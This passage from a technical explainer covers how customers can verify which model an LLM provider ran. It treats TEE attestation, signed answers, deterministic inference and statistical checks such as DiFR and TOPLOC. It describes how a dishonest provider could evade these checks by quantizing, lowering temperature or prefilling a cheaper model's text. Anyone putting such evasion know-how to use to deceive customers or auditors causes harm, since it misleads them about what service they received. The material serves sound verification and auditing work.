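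With either method, the checking ends once the weights are in the GPU. After that, the customer relies on the GPU's firewall to keep them unchanged.

### Signing the answer

An attested machine may handle thousands of requests, none of which appear in its start-up report. The hardware could produce a new attestation for every answer, but it takes less work for the software in the TEE to create a key pair when it starts and have the hardware include the public key in an attestation. The software then signs each answer with the private key, which stays in protected memory. Any signature that verifies against the public key must come from the attested software, unless that software has leaked the private key.

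Duddu and He built their system for people who want an LLM to work on their confidential data without showing the data to each other. Two banks could, for instance, have it look for types of fraud that appear in both of their lists of suspicious accounts. Neither bank runs the machine, so each needs proof of what happened to its data. In slightly simplified notation, the TEE issues three signatures:

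σ_model = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

σ_input = Sign(H(input), nonce)

σ_answer = Sign(H(system prompt, σ_input, σ_model, output), nonce)

H is SHA-256. The third signature contains the first two, so changing the weights, input, system prompt or output invalidates it. Each signature also carries a type tag, so nobody can present one type as another.

The customer in the example knows the prompt and the answer, so they can recompute the hashes, check the three signatures and compare H(weights) with the value the provider published in March. If the provider wants to keep its system prompt confidential, the last signature has to cover a hash of the system prompt instead of its text, because nobody can recompute a hash without the whole input. The provider must also have published a commitment to the system prompt, so that the customer can compare it with that hash.

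These signatures leave out the temperature and the seed, so a provider could still try many seeds and pass on the answer it prefers. The software in the TEE can prevent this by using a fixed rule to derive the seed from the request and the customer's nonce. The CPU has measured the software, so a verifier who has read the rule can rely on the software to follow it.

Signing takes very little time. Duddu and He used a server with Intel TDX and a single H100. In one of their tasks, with two to six parties, measuring and attesting took 6 to 11 milliseconds per party when done by hardware, and about half a millisecond with a key created inside the TEE. A query to their models took about two to three seconds, so a provider that runs its model in a TEE has no good reason to leave its answers unsigned.

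### Covering many answers with one signature

A provider that prefers to have the hardware itself sign can spread the cost over many answers with the kind of hash tree used for the weights. Duddu and He give an example with four parties, A to D. The TEE hashes each party's question and output into a leaf, L_A to L_D, and computes

root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

The hardware signs only the root. Party C receives its own leaf, the leaf L_D and the hash H(L_A, L_B). It can use these to recompute the root and check the signature without seeing anyone else's question or output. In a batch of 1,000 answers, each customer would need ten such hashes, or 320 bytes.

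The leaves need a secret random value, as short items in a commitment do. Without it, C could guess D's question and output and check the guess against L_D.

In the measurements above, hardware attestation had 34–39% less overhead per party with six parties than with two. Signing with the key inside the TEE still had less than a tenth of that overhead, and customers don't have to wait for a batch to fill up.

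### Convincing someone who was not there

Many services attest the connection instead of the answer. On Tinfoil's servers, the TEE creates the key pair for TLS (the encryption behind "https" addresses), and the attestation includes the public key. The customer's software checks that the server it reaches uses this key. If so, the connection ends inside the TEE, and the attested software sent whatever comes back over it.

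This convinces only the customer. Once a TLS connection is open, both ends protect their messages with the same secret keys, so the customer could have fabricated a transcript of the conversation. An arbitrator who sees the transcript later cannot tell whether the TEE or the customer wrote the answer. A signed record avoids this problem because the customer never had the private key used to sign it. Duddu and He give a regulator as an example of an outsider who could check such a record.

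At the time of the exchange, the customer has to save the prompt, the answer, the nonce, the signatures, and the attestation that contains the public key, along with its certificates and reference values. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, an audit of one such service by a programmer who writes software for it, points out that restarting the machine erases the private key and creates a new one. After a restart, a customer who did not save the signature cannot get a replacement.

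The nonce is also less useful to an arbitrator than to the customer, who knows when they chose it. Anyone else needs a date from another source, such as the timestamp authority that dated the commitment. If the manufacturer later revokes a certificate, the arbitrator can also use the date to check whether the signature was made before the revocation.

Verification is more complicated when a service uses several machines. Tinfoil's customers connect to the router, which has its own TEE and checks the attestation of the machine with the model before it forwards anything. The table that assigns a repository to each model is part of the router's program, so the router's measurement covers it. The customer therefore relies on the router's code to check the model. A signed record is simpler to verify if the machine that ran the model signs the answer itself, because an arbitrator then doesn't have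 to examine the router as well.

### A checklist for the verifier

Someone who receives a signed answer from the provider in the example should do the following.

1. Check the CPU report's signature and follow the certificates to a root certificate obtained independently of the provider. Ask the manufacturer about revoked certificates.
2. Check the nonce, or the timestamp if someone else chose the nonce.
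3. Compare the measurements of firmware, kernel and command line with reference values for software that outsiders can read and rebuild.
4. Make sure that a genuine GPU in full confidential mode passed its own attestation, and that the report came from a GPU attached to this VM.
5. Find the root hash that the measurement covers and compare it with the entry of 1 March. A match with the provider's latest release is not enough.
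6. Compare the rest of the manifest too, including the inference program, its start command and the chat template.
7. Look for ways around the measurement, such as remote login, a writable disk with programs on it, or code and adapters that the machine downloads after it has started.
8. Confirm that a failed check stops the machine. A check that only writes a line in a log protects nobody.
9. Check that the attestation contains the public key that belongs to the signature on the answer.
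10. Recompute the hashes of the prompt, the system prompt and the answer, and verify the signature over them.

Software can do most of this in a moment. Points 3, 7 and 8 require someone to read the code, but only once per release, and customers can share the result.

### What one audit found

Services that run models in TEEs mostly advertise privacy, and their attestations may cover much less than the checklist requires. The audit just mentioned examined Venice, a company whose AI services include an encrypted mode. The auditor wrote venice-e2ee-proxy, a program that encrypts prompts on the customer's computer before they go to Venice. A gateway run by another company, Phala, decrypts the prompt inside an Intel TDX machine and forwards it to a second attested machine, which passes it to a GPU server. The auditor verified the chain as far as the second machine.

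The hardware part worked. The customer's software encrypts prompts to a key that appears in a TDX attestation, so Venice's network carries only encrypted prompts. The problems were in the software the gateway had loaded. The gateway ran a development version of its system image and built its program at start-up, using files kept from earlier runs, instead of loading a fixed program with a known hash. Someone may have installed a key for remote login with full rights, and the attestation does not show whether anyone has. The settings allowed error logs that could expose fragments of failed requests. On Venice's route, the gateway recorded the result of its check on the next machine but did not stop if the check failed.

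The most important finding for identifying a model is that the measured claims did not cover the model weights or the software that serves them. A customer could check every signature in the chain and still have no evidence of which model wrote the answer. The auditor nevertheless considers the service better than a mere promise not to log prompts, which is a fair assessment of its privacy.

This is one person's audit of one service, and Venice may have changed its setup since. The auditor cites Andrew Miller, who runs a public dashboard that tests about twenty such providers every day and compares what their attestations prove with what the companies claim. According to the auditor, Miller's separate report on Venice also concluded that the attestation covers only part of the path.

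## Making a second run reproduce the first

A signed answer from a TEE needs no second run. But if the provider in the example answered from an ordinary machine on 1 September, someone has to run the model again inside a TEE, using the committed record, and compare the texts. The texts often differ even with the same weights, prompt and seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, and that order depends on what else the server is processing at the time.

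### From a rounding error to a different answer

Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. So

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits and round to 16 bits at the end, so most errors in practice are smaller than this. But a total close to the midpoint between two bfloat16 values can still round up or down depending on the order of the additions.

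A model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes and passes the results through dozens of layers, so a difference in one sum spreads to many others and eventually changes the scores that the sampler uses to pick the next token. At temperature zero, the sampler takes the token with the highest score, so a tiny change matters only if the top two tokens are almost tied. At higher temperatures, the sampler also uses a random number generated from the seed, and a tiny change can alter its choice even if the seed is the same. For example, suppose the seed produces 0.7312 and the sampler picks a certain token if the token's probability is above that number. If the probability shifts from 0.7313 to 0.7311, the sampler picks a different token.

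Each token depends on those before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server processed several together. The first few hundred tokens of an answer were typically the same in both runs, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, the two versions of most answers had almost no further stretch in common.

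The changes can affect a model's answers as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

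### Why the order changes

Running an LLM normally involves no step where the result depends on which GPU thread finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed this in September 2025, contradicting the popular explanation that outputs vary between runs because threads finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives the same bits every time. A server that processed exactly the same requests in the same groupings would give the same answers.

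In practice the groupings keep changing. A server processes requests in batches to use the GPU more efficiently, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with two GPU processors that add up rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, the processors split it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Other people's requests can therefore change the order of the additions, and possibly the result.

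To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the GPU kernels, the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication, with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical, which is strong evidence that batch size had caused the differences. However, the experiment could detect only causes that vary from one request to the next, and a re-run months later has to deal with others.

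One of these is the choice of kernel. Inference programs choose kernels and their settings according to batch size, so a server can change the order of additions even if each kernel has a fixed order. Some programs also try several versions of a kernel at startup and keep the fastest. Yang and colleagues point out that these versions are mathematically equivalent but may produce different bits, so two identical machines could end up using different versions.

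How the server handles earlier text can also change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel handles text in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handled separately, the cached tokens need three blocks and the new ones need two, whereas all 128 tokens together fill exactly four, so the additions are grouped differently. The same problem affects the quick check of a finished answer by prefill. When Xin and colleagues used prefill to recompute answers with standard software, only 1.0–47.7% of the tokens had exactly the same probability as in the original run.

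*Vosti* (2026) lists other server features that can change the result, such as splitting long prompts into chunks and speculative decoding, in which the server drafts several tokens with little compute and has the model check them together. Fixing the kernels doesn't prevent these differences, because the features can change the input the kernels receive.

When a model is too big for one GPU, each GPU computes part of a sum and the server then combines the parts. Changing the number of GPUs or the method of combining their results also changes the order of the additions.

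Different types of GPU can give different results even for a single operation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. Even on one machine, a driver update can change the output bits, because the driver sometimes compiles kernels itself when it loads them.

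### Removing the effect of the batch

A provider could process every request alone, but this would waste most of the GPU's capacity. Processing only the re-run by itself would not help, because the original answer came from a batch. To reproduce that answer, the provider would have to reconstruct the whole batch, including other customers' prompts.

Batch-invariant kernels, like those in the Feynman experiment, avoid this by using the same order of additions for every batch size. For the sum above, such a kernel might always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when splitting the row saves no time. vLLM and SGLang, another widely used inference program, both now have a deterministic mode based on this idea.

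Deterministic inference is slower, but how much slower varies widely. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-weight model in 26 seconds using standard vLLM and in 42 seconds using its faster batch-invariant version. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24–36%, also for an 8-billion-weight model. For larger models on four H100s, Xin and colleagues found that the time per token rose to 1.6–6.3 times normal in SGLang and 2.8–10.3 times normal in vLLM. Few providers would accept slowdowns that large for all their traffic.

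Newer methods slow the model much less. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that outputs vary because the software switches between them. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that chooses the kernels, finds the few values through which the batch influences the choice, and fixes those values before the service starts. With settings tuned to the load, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. Detent also reproduced every token's probability exactly when the team recomputed finished answers, so the quick prefill check works with it.

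CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, leaves most kernels unchanged and fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every decode batch to the same size with dummy entries. In one test, a decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 have made their whole system batch-invariant and report that their matrix multiplication is as fast as the usual method in most important cases. If these results hold on other systems, loss of speed will be a weak reason for not making a service reproducible.

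### Decode, verify and roll back

LLM-42, the method of Gond and colleagues, lets the server make small errors and corrects them before the customer sees the text. It relies on the fact that most kernels use the same order of additions whenever the batch has the same size. A request goes through these steps:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other prompts, which makes the first token reproducible.
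2. It decodes the next few dozen tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
3. It runs these tokens through the model again in a verification pass that always has the same size. Like prefill, this is quick.
4. If the pass gives the same tokens, the server releases them. Otherwise it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the verified token at that position, discards the rest and goes back to step 2.

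The server also replaces the intermediate results it has cached with those from the verification pass, so that small errors can't affect later tokens.

LLM-42 verifies only the requests that need reproducible answers. With eleven simultaneous requests, one of which had to be reproducible, it generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in SGLang's normal mode and about 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows down the whole batch. When all requests had to be reproducible, LLM-42 discarded and recomputed up to 11% of tokens when the requests were all available from the start, and typically more than 6% when they arrived over time.

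The provider in the example can't take full advantage of this, since it doesn't know on 1 September which answer a customer will dispute. Unless the contract limits challenges to requests marked in advance, every answer has to be reproducible. When every answer had to be reproducible, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight tests. In the eighth it was 6% slower than that mode and about 40% slower than normal operation. Gond and colleagues measured speed only for an 8-billion-weight model, and their prototype can't reuse cached text between the turns of a conversation. For a service where any answer may be disputed, Detent looks like the better choice.

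### The same bits on a different GPU

All these methods assume that the re-run uses the same type of GPU and the same software, and splits the model across GPUs in the same way. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover changes to any of these.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) goes further with RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that fixes the order of arithmetic across different GPUs. The researchers needed it for a protocol in which two untrusted machines run the same program and a referee settles any disagreement. Multiplying two matrices requires many separate sums. RepOps lets the GPU compute these sums in parallel, but adds the terms within each sum strictly in order. In the first version, Llama-3.1-8B took about twice as long to run on an A100 as with standard software, and a smaller Llama model took more than three times as long on an older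 T4.

Both sides of that comparison used 32-bit numbers, so it understates the overhead for a provider that normally uses 16 bits. The 140 GB of weights in the example would also grow to 280 GB. The library has since added support for shorter formats, several GPUs, CPUs and Apple's chips. Where chips differ, it makes them all follow one convention, such as treating numbers very close to zero as zero. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same numbers.

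Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, used this version to train a model with 1.6 billion weights. On one machine with eight H100s, training in bfloat16 was 12.2 times slower than with well-optimised standard software, and 6.8 times slower with 8-bit integers. Training involves more than inference does, but these figures suggest that exact agreement between different chips still slows computation substantially. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* advertises "bitwise-exact reproducibility across devices" for an automated judge, where the slowdown may be easier to justify than in a busy chat service.

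Another approach is to use integers. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each repeat their own results exactly and still disagree with each other. It proposes using 8-bit integers with scale factors that are powers of two. Computers add integers exactly as long as the total doesn't overflow, so the order of addition doesn't change the result, and multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding. The provider would have to commit to the 8-bit version of the model in March, since its answers may differ from those of the 16-bit version.

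### Comparing hashes

If the second run reproduces the first exactly, the last step of the scheme only has to check whether two hashes are equal. The provider publishes or signs a hash of the answer's tokens on 1 September, and the TEE hashes the tokens from the re-run. Nobody has to decide how much difference is acceptable, so a dishonest provider can't hide a cheaper model within a permitted margin.

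Matching tokens are weak evidence that the same model ran if the answer is short. A completely different model would have a good chance of giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The provider should therefore also record a hash of the scores behind each token. Even a slightly quantized copy of the model would almost certainly produce some scores that differ in at least one bit.

Comparing hashes shows whether two runs differ, but not by how much. A new driver that changes one bit in one score causes the comparison to fail just as a substituted model would, so an honest provider can lose a dispute through carelessness. The provider can reduce this risk by regularly re-running a few old answers. A test could instead tolerate small differences, but then the two sides would have to agree on a threshold.

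### What the provider has to keep

Xin and colleagues write the output of a model as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

x is the prompt, s is the seed, M is the model's code and weights, and D is the deployment, meaning the inference program, the GPUs and the way the model is divided among them. T is the set of values Detent fixes in advance, and B is the state of the batch, including other people's requests. Batch invariance means B has no effect on y. The provider must be able to restore everything else months later, which in the example means keeping the following.

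| What to keep | Where to commit to it | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The complete input as token numbers, with any hidden instruction | Record of 1 September | The re-run answers a different prompt |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | Record of 1 September | The sampler draws different tokens |
| Hashes of the output tokens and their scores | Record of 1 September | The provider can change the answer it claims to have given |
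| The inference program and its compiled kernels | Manifest of 1 March | A newer version adds in a different order |
| The choice of kernels and any values fixed for batch invariance | Manifest of 1 March | The program picks other kernels when it restarts |
| The type and number of GPUs, and the division of the model among them | Manifest of 1 March | The GPUs round differently or combine their results in a different order |

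A software update counts as a new version of the manifest, and the provider has to keep the old software for as long as customers can challenge the answers that software produced.

Keeping old software can conflict with the security of the TEE. By the time of the dispute, the manufacturer may have found a flaw in the September driver or firmware, and a careful verifier would then reject an attestation that includes it. But a newer driver might change the bits. The provider can reduce this risk by archiving the kernels as machine code for its type of GPU, so the driver doesn't have to compile them. It should also check in advance that a re-run in confidential mode matches an answer from an ordinary machine. A different connection between the GPUs could change how they combine their sums, although encrypting the transfers doesn't alter the arithmetic.

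Exact reproduction is realistic for the 70-billion-weight model in the example, since Xin and colleagues tested Detent on a Llama model of that size with four H100s. If the customer complains in December, the provider rents or keeps four H100s that support confidential mode, loads the archived software and the weights of 1 March, and has the TEE process the recorded prompt and answer. The TEE recomputes the scores, applies the seed and checks that it would have drawn each recorded token. If all the hashes match, the committed model gives exactly this answer to this input.

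All of this depends on the settings the provider used on 1 September. If it ran standard vLLM that day, the answer contains rounding errors that depend on a batch nobody can reconstruct. Turning on a deterministic mode in December would make the re-runs agree with one another, but they could still differ from the answer the customer received.

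## Comparing two runs that differ slightly

An honest provider that ran standard vLLM on 1 September could fail a hash comparison. When *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reran one fixed model on one fixed input, four of 20 repeats differed from the first run. A checker can instead measure how far the provider's tokens are from those the committed model would have chosen, and accept differences small enough to come from rounding. For this, the provider needs only the record of the prompt, settings, seed and answer, not special kernels.

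### One pass over the finished answer

The checker runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the model in one prefill pass instead of generating the answer again. This gives the logits (the scores of all possible next tokens) at every position, based on the text the provider had at that point. If the two runs give different results for token 40, the comparison at token 41 still starts from the same text.

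Prefill is faster than decode because the GPU reads the weights from memory once and uses them for hundreds of tokens, instead of reading them again for each new token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts prefill throughput at 3 to 10 times that of decode. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) claims that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, but it takes this figure from earlier papers rather than measuring it.

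The saving applies only to the answer, since the checker has to process the prompt just as the provider did. A one-line answer about a 100-page document takes almost as much work to check as to generate.

### What the seed fixes

vLLM picks each token with this rule:

token = argmax(logit / temperature + noise)

Here argmax means the token with the highest total. The seed determines a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary. These values follow the Gumbel distribution, so the chance that a token has the highest total equals its sampling probability. A checker who knows the seed can recompute all the noise.

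Suppose the temperature is 1 and the logits for "river", "lake" and "sea" are 12.0, 11.2 and 9.0. The seed gives noise of 0.3, 1.4 and 0.9, so the totals are 12.3, 12.6 and 9.9, and the model outputs "lake". A checker without the seed would have to accept "river" too, because it is the more likely word. With the seed known, the model could output "river" only if rounding errors closed the gap of 0.3 between the top two totals, which rarely happens.

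Karvonen and colleagues, who developed DiFR, report that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the checker, but some of their detailed results are lower. About 99% of tokens matched for two models with 8 billion weights, while 95% to almost 100% matched for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, depending on the GPU and software. Where the tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates. Rinberg and colleagues found more than one plausible token at about 2% of positions. In a 500-token answer, a dishonest provider could therefore choose freely at about ten positions, usually between two tokens.

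The checker has to copy the provider's sampling program exactly. Rinberg and colleagues mention that Ollama, a program for running models, sometimes skips the random draw when only one token is left to choose from. If the checker's program draws a number anyway, its later random numbers no longer match the provider's, and an honest answer looks wrong from then on. With speculative decoding, the provider would also have to record whether each token came from the draft, replaced a rejected draft token, or was an extra one at the end. Karvonen and colleagues outline a check for this but haven't tested it.

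### Scoring the tokens

DiFR gives each of the provider's tokens a margin, which is the amount by which it loses to the checker's choice:

margin = (ℓ[c] + T·g[c]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

ℓ stands for the logits, g for the noise and T for the temperature, while c is the checker's token and p the provider's. This is the sampling rule multiplied by the temperature, which does not change the winner. If the tokens are the same, the margin is zero. In the example, a provider that wrote "sea" would get a margin of 12.6 − 9.9 = 2.7. The checker caps very large margins, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

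Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used H200 or A100 GPUs, one or four at a time. Each dishonest run made one change, such as rounding the weights to four bits or storing the key-value cache of earlier tokens in eight bits.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, and includes DiFR's second method, the activation fingerprint. The AUC is the probability that a random dishonest batch of tokens scores worse than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The numbers in brackets are a stricter measure, based only on thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

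| Method | Tokens in the batch | AUC for 4-bit weights | AUC for 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 100 | 0.978 (0.792) | 0.832 (0.537) |
| Token margin | 300 | 0.9993 (0.977) | 0.922 (0.587) |
| Token margin | 1,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.979 (0.718) |
| Token margin | 10,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| Activation fingerprint | 2 | 0.9997 (0.985) | 0.951 (0.571) |
| Activation fingerprint | 16 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (0.998) |

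The token margin needs hundreds of tokens because the 4-bit copies still chose the same token as the originals 92–93% of the time. The paper reports an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but this slightly overstates the test's performance for an auditor who must avoid false accusations. On the stricter measure, the test needs closer to 1,000 tokens.

The margin test didn't detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on this model, even with 10,000 tokens, because the honest runs on different GPUs varied too much. When the checker used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A provider should therefore record its hardware and software in the manifest even if it doesn't aim for exact reproduction.

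Someone also has to decide which variations count as honest. The unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B, run with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, differed from the reference about as much as the version with an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left those Hugging Face runs out of the honest group. If an auditor included them, a provider could compress its cache without being noticed.

The main baseline was cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the checker's model assigns to each of the provider's tokens. It needs no seed, but it takes roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect quantization, and providers can easily evade it. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to four bits raises the average, but a provider can bring it back down by lowering the temperature to 0.89. The cross-entropy test then performed near chance, while the token margin still detected the quantization.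 Cross-entropy did detect the small rise in temperature that the margin missed, so it makes sense to run both.

In November 2025 the team tried the margin test on five companies serving Llama-3.1-8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. This kind of test is better at finding mistakes than fraud, because a provider could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

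### Fingerprints of the computation

When a quantized model picks the same token as the original, the text doesn't show that the model was quantized. The activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its logits, still differ. A provider can save a compressed fingerprint of these activations while generating an answer and commit to the fingerprint along with the rest of the record. The checker then computes its own fingerprint in the prefill pass and compares the two.

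For DiFR's fingerprint, both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. They multiply it by the activations a, a list of 4,096 or more numbers per token, and get a much shorter list:

f = P·a

The score is the distance between the provider's f and the checker's f. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a few numbers per token are enough. As the table shows, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. With four tokens, detection was perfect even on the stricter measure.

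TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, keeps only the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values suffer less from rounding than small ones, which may be left over after two almost equal numbers cancel. Storing the positions of the 128 values would take more space than the values themselves, so TOPLOC avoids storing them:

1. The provider finds the 128 largest activations and their positions.
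2. It picks a number m for which all the positions leave different remainders when divided by m.
3. It computes the polynomial that passes through the 128 pairs of remainder and value, and stores its 128 coefficients and m. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for all the last-layer activations of 32 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.
4. The checker finds its own 128 largest activations and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If both runs agree on a position, the polynomial returns the provider's value for it.
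5. The checker compares the values. A 16-bit number has an exponent, which sets its approximate size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 90 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the rest differ by more than 10 on average or have a median difference above 8.

In tests with different GPUs and kernels, every honest run passed, and at most 28 exponents differed. TOPLOC also rejected every answer from a different model and every computation in 16 bits that should have used 32. It detected three kinds of hidden instruction, including one that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. The team chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in these experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the thresholds had been chosen beforehand, 2,000 answers without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate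 of up to about 0.15%.

TOPLOC is worse at detecting milder changes. Ong and colleagues found only a small gap between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they did not test compressed caches. Karvonen and colleagues tested compressed caches, with thresholds fitted to each case. When the provider used A100s and the checker used H200s, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 7.25 bytes for DiFR's fingerprint.

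Both fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could run any text through the right model and record a perfect fingerprint. It could therefore generate the answer with a small model and run the large one over it in a single prefill pass. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would save no money by faking the text, since it would have to run the expensive model anyway, but a prefill pass is much cheaper than decoding with the large model. Ong and colleagues concede that TOPLOC can't detect this substitution. The token margin can, because many of the small model's tokens would differ from those the large model would select with the same seed. An auditor should therefore use a fingerprint together with the token margin, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend for critical uses.

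### How many answers to check

If a provider quantizes its model for every customer, a handful of long answers will reveal it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes such persistent deviations from intermittent ones, which take more checks to find. Suppose a share f of the answers is wrong, the auditor checks each answer with probability a, and the test makes no mistakes. Each answer then exposes the provider with probability af, and the chance that n answers expose it is

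P = 1 − (1 − af)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are bad and the auditor checks 1% of 50,000 answers (f = a = 1%, n = 50,000), it makes about 500 checks and has a 99.3% chance of catching the provider. After the first 10,000 answers, the chance is 63%. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that when 1% of answers are bad, 460 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one. The chance of catching the provider depends far more on the number of checks than on the volume of traffic, so a large service can check a smaller share of its answers. If only one answer in 1,000 is bad, the same 500 checks have just a 39% chance of catching the provider.

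Checking 1% of answers at 3 to 10 times the speed of decoding adds about 0.1–0.3% to the work of generating answers and 1% to the work of processing prompts.

The formula works only if the provider can't tell in advance which answers the auditor will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that a trustworthy log contains every prompt, answer and seed. They wrote for a company that fears an intruder on its own inference servers, so the company can keep the log. In the example, the provider is the suspect and needs stricter rules. It could put each day's records into a hash tree and publish the root. A random number it can't influence would then select the answers to check. Each customer should also receive a proof that their answer is in the tree, because otherwise the provider could leave out the answers it generated with a cheaper model. As with signed answers, the seeds must come from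 the customer or a fixed rule.

### When the test makes mistakes

Suppose the test flags every dishonest answer but also 1% of the honest ones. In 500 checks, an honest provider gets about five flags, and a provider that cheats on 1% of its answers gets about ten. A single flag no longer shows cheating, because an honest provider would get at least one 99.3% of the time. To accuse fewer than 1% of honest providers, the auditor has to require at least 12 flags in 500 checks, which catches the dishonest provider only about 30% of the time.

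With 5,000 checks, the auditor would catch the dishonest provider over 99% of the time. A better test would need fewer checks. If it flagged only 0.01% of honest answers, the auditor could act on two flags, and 500 checks would catch the dishonest provider 96% of the time. The same hundredfold gap appears in Rinberg and colleagues' description of their own detector, which judges individual tokens. Their abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while their list of contributions gives 0.01%.

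False alarms may come in clusters, although these calculations treat them as independent. A new driver could push many honest answers over the threshold on the same day. Ong and colleagues also warn that a hostile customer could search for prompts that make rounding errors unusually large, so that an honest provider fails. An auditor who finds many flags should look at what the flagged answers have in common before accusing anyone.

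### One altered answer

A provider that wants to change a single important answer has little to fear from a random audit. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives the exact probability for a similar problem, finding altered pieces of a weight file. If m of N pieces are altered and the checker examines k of them at random, it finds at least one altered piece with probability

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

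where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces from N. For m = 1 this is just k/N. An auditor who checks 500 of 50,000 answers therefore has a 1% chance of picking the altered one, and would have to check half of all answers to have an even chance. Customers need the right to demand a check of a particular answer.

When the check has only one answer to work with, a fingerprint can reveal a quantized model from a few tokens, but the token margin may need more tokens than the answer contains. Averages also don't help if the provider changed only one word. If it changed "no" to "yes" at the start of the answer and let the committed model write the rest, every later token would pass, because the checker's model also continues from "yes". Only the margin of the changed token would show the change.

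However, a large margin can occur by chance. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score. If such tokens occur independently, an honest 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one. But if the customer names "yes" as the disputed word before the check, an honest provider would get the worst score on that word in only about 1 in 1,000 cases.

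Rinberg and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by also checking the token's rank before the noise is added. Most honestly generated tokens are among the 16 with the highest logits, so a token that fails both tests is much more suspicious. If "yes" and "no" had almost the same total, the change would pass every test, since rounding alone could have caused it.

### A checker inside a TEE

Anyone who runs these checks needs the weights and the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues note that outsiders can't use DiFR on a model with secret weights. Even with an open-weight model, a random audit would involve reading other customers' conversations. A TEE avoids both problems, because the provider can run the checker on its own premises and outsiders can still trust the result:

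1. The TEE loads the weights and compares their root hash with the one from 1 March.
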